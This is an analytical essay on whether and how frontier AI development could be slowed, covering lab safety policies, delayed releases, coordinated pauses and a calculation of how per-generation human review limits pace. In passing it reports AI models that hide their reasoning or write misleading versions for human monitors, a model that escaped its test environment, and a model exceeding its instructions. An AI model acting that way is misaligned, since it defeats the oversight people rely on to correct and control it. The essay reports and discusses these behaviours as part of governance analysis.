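Reaching the threshold has fairly mild consequences. Anthropic plans to record critical AI development work, use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by both staff and AI systems, test its models' alignment systematically and report on its progress. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the commitment at this threshold as pursuing the relevant goals in the company's own safety roadmap. Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause appropriate, but it says of the stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry that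 "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its planned measures may slow research a little if staff have to wait for the checks, but they are mainly meant to help people see what is happening while research continues.

A threshold that did require a stop might also take effect too late. Anthropic admitted in a filing on 2 November that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it happened. Counting expected as well as observed progress partly solves this problem, but relies on forecasts that may be wrong.

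### Why keeping a model private may not slow research

Companies and officials have been more willing to delay releases than to stop research. In June, the US government asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 gradually, with officials approving access customer by customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). On 28 September, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was public before the end of November, so customers waited only weeks.

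The concern has since spread to unreleased models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported on 24 November that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models were safe to release. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates described models that are difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and some said the most advanced ones hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for human monitors. Some staff think researchers can fix this, while others want the companies to stop training new models. The companies have also debated keeping future frontier models for internal use only.

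Keeping a model internal would do little by itself to slow AI research, because the model can help build its successor without being released. It could even speed up research by freeing chips that would have served customers. In September, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because heavy use of Astra had strained its computing capacity, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). If OpenAI had kept Astra internal, it could have used some of that capacity for research.

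Over several years, the lost sales would leave a company with less money for chips. But if AI displaces human researchers within a year of reaching expert level, the company could complete the transition with the chips it already has.

Withholding a model from customers slows research if the company applies the same standard to its own use. A model that exceeds its instructions is a hazard both when customers use it and when it does research with access to the company's code and training runs. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out separate safeguards for each stage: isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and protection against misuse after release. With separate safeguards, a model that isn't ready for customers could still do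 research for the company.

Stopping training has a more direct effect, and OpenAI did this in August. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also mentions early evidence that Astra might have reached the company's critical threshold for cyberattack ability. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks later. The launch shows that a pause in training need not interrupt the supply of new products, though it doesn't show how long the pause lasted.

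OpenAI went further in September, arguing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Such a rule would slow research itself, because it would apply before a company has a better model to use.

### Could everyone slow down together?

In June, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did so too and everyone could verify it. It argued that a pause by one company would mainly change who was in the lead. A joint pause would need well-resourced companies in several countries to agree on what starts and ends it and who decides. Each would also have to confirm that the others had stopped, which would be hard because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos.

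On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Fortune, 2026). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) adds that they explicitly accepted that no company could feasibly slow down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone would be better off if all held back, but each does better by continuing, whatever the others do. Removing the dilemma would take an agreement that companies could enforce, which a statement of support does not provide.

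At a staff meeting in September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, raised the idea of a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals. OpenAI has since made a more specific proposal, which *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises. It would limit how far future systems may exceed human abilities, and raise the limit in steps as confidence in safety grows. At each step, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate, starting with how well people can monitor a model. Of these proposals, this one is the most directly relevant to the time between expert-level AI and displacement, because it would hold systems back just after they passed human level. But OpenAI did not specify where the first limit should be or how a company would pass the check.

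AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests starting with rules in the United States alone. It argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have less capable American models to draw on. If so, the United States could gain some time without a treaty. The argument would weaken once Chinese companies could automate their own research, which is when extra time would be most valuable.

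Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could limit how much AI capabilities may increase in a given period. Governments could also require independent tests before a company uses a new model internally, a stage that decisions about public release don't cover. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could abuse badly designed rules by slowing every company except one it favours.

The Internet Governance Project (2026) disputes that a slowdown is worth having, noting that people are still here three years after the first prominent call for a pause and that US unemployment was only 4.3%. This suggests why governments may hesitate to accept the drawbacks of a slowdown before they see serious harm, though it doesn't show how fast AI research will go. If the transition took only months, governments would have little time to act once they saw that harm.

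### How much time would human review add?

Even without a pause, a company might insist that people review each new generation of models before using it to develop the next. Suppose each generation contains 26 weeks' worth of progress at the pace of human research. If AI makes development s times as fast and the review takes R weeks, each generation takes 26/s + R weeks. The pace of progress, relative to human research, is then

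26 / (26/s + R)

and it can't exceed 26/R, however fast development becomes.

| Review per generation | Pace if development is twice as fast | Ten times as fast | 100 times as fast | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 1 week | 1.9 | 7.2 | 21 | 26 |
| 4 weeks | 1.5 | 3.9 | 6.1 | 6.5 |
| 13 weeks | 1 | 1.7 | 2 | 2 |

A review of fixed length slows progress by a larger share as development speeds up. Four weeks of review for each generation slows progress by about a quarter when development is twice as fast as before, and by about three fifths when it is ten times as fast. At ten times the speed, developing a generation takes only 2.6 weeks, so the company spends most of its time waiting for the reviewers.

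Forethought thinks three years of progress would be enough to get from fully automated AI research to systems well beyond people in many fields. In this example, that is six generations. With development ten times as fast, they would take just under four months without review, about nine months with a four-week review of each generation, and about 22 months with 13-week reviews. For the transition to take ten years, each review would have to last about 19 months.

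A company in a hurry could reduce these delays. If it put a year's progress into each generation, four-week reviews would allow a pace of 5.7 instead of 3.9, though reviewers would have to assess a much larger change each time. It could also let the previous model continue research during the review, so that the review would delay only the extra help from the new model.

The quickest way to shorten the review is to have AI systems do it. But Chan and colleagues call reliable oversight by AI an unsolved problem and note that recent generations of models have become harder to oversee. Human reviewers would therefore need more time for each generation, while competition would give the company more reason to shorten the review.
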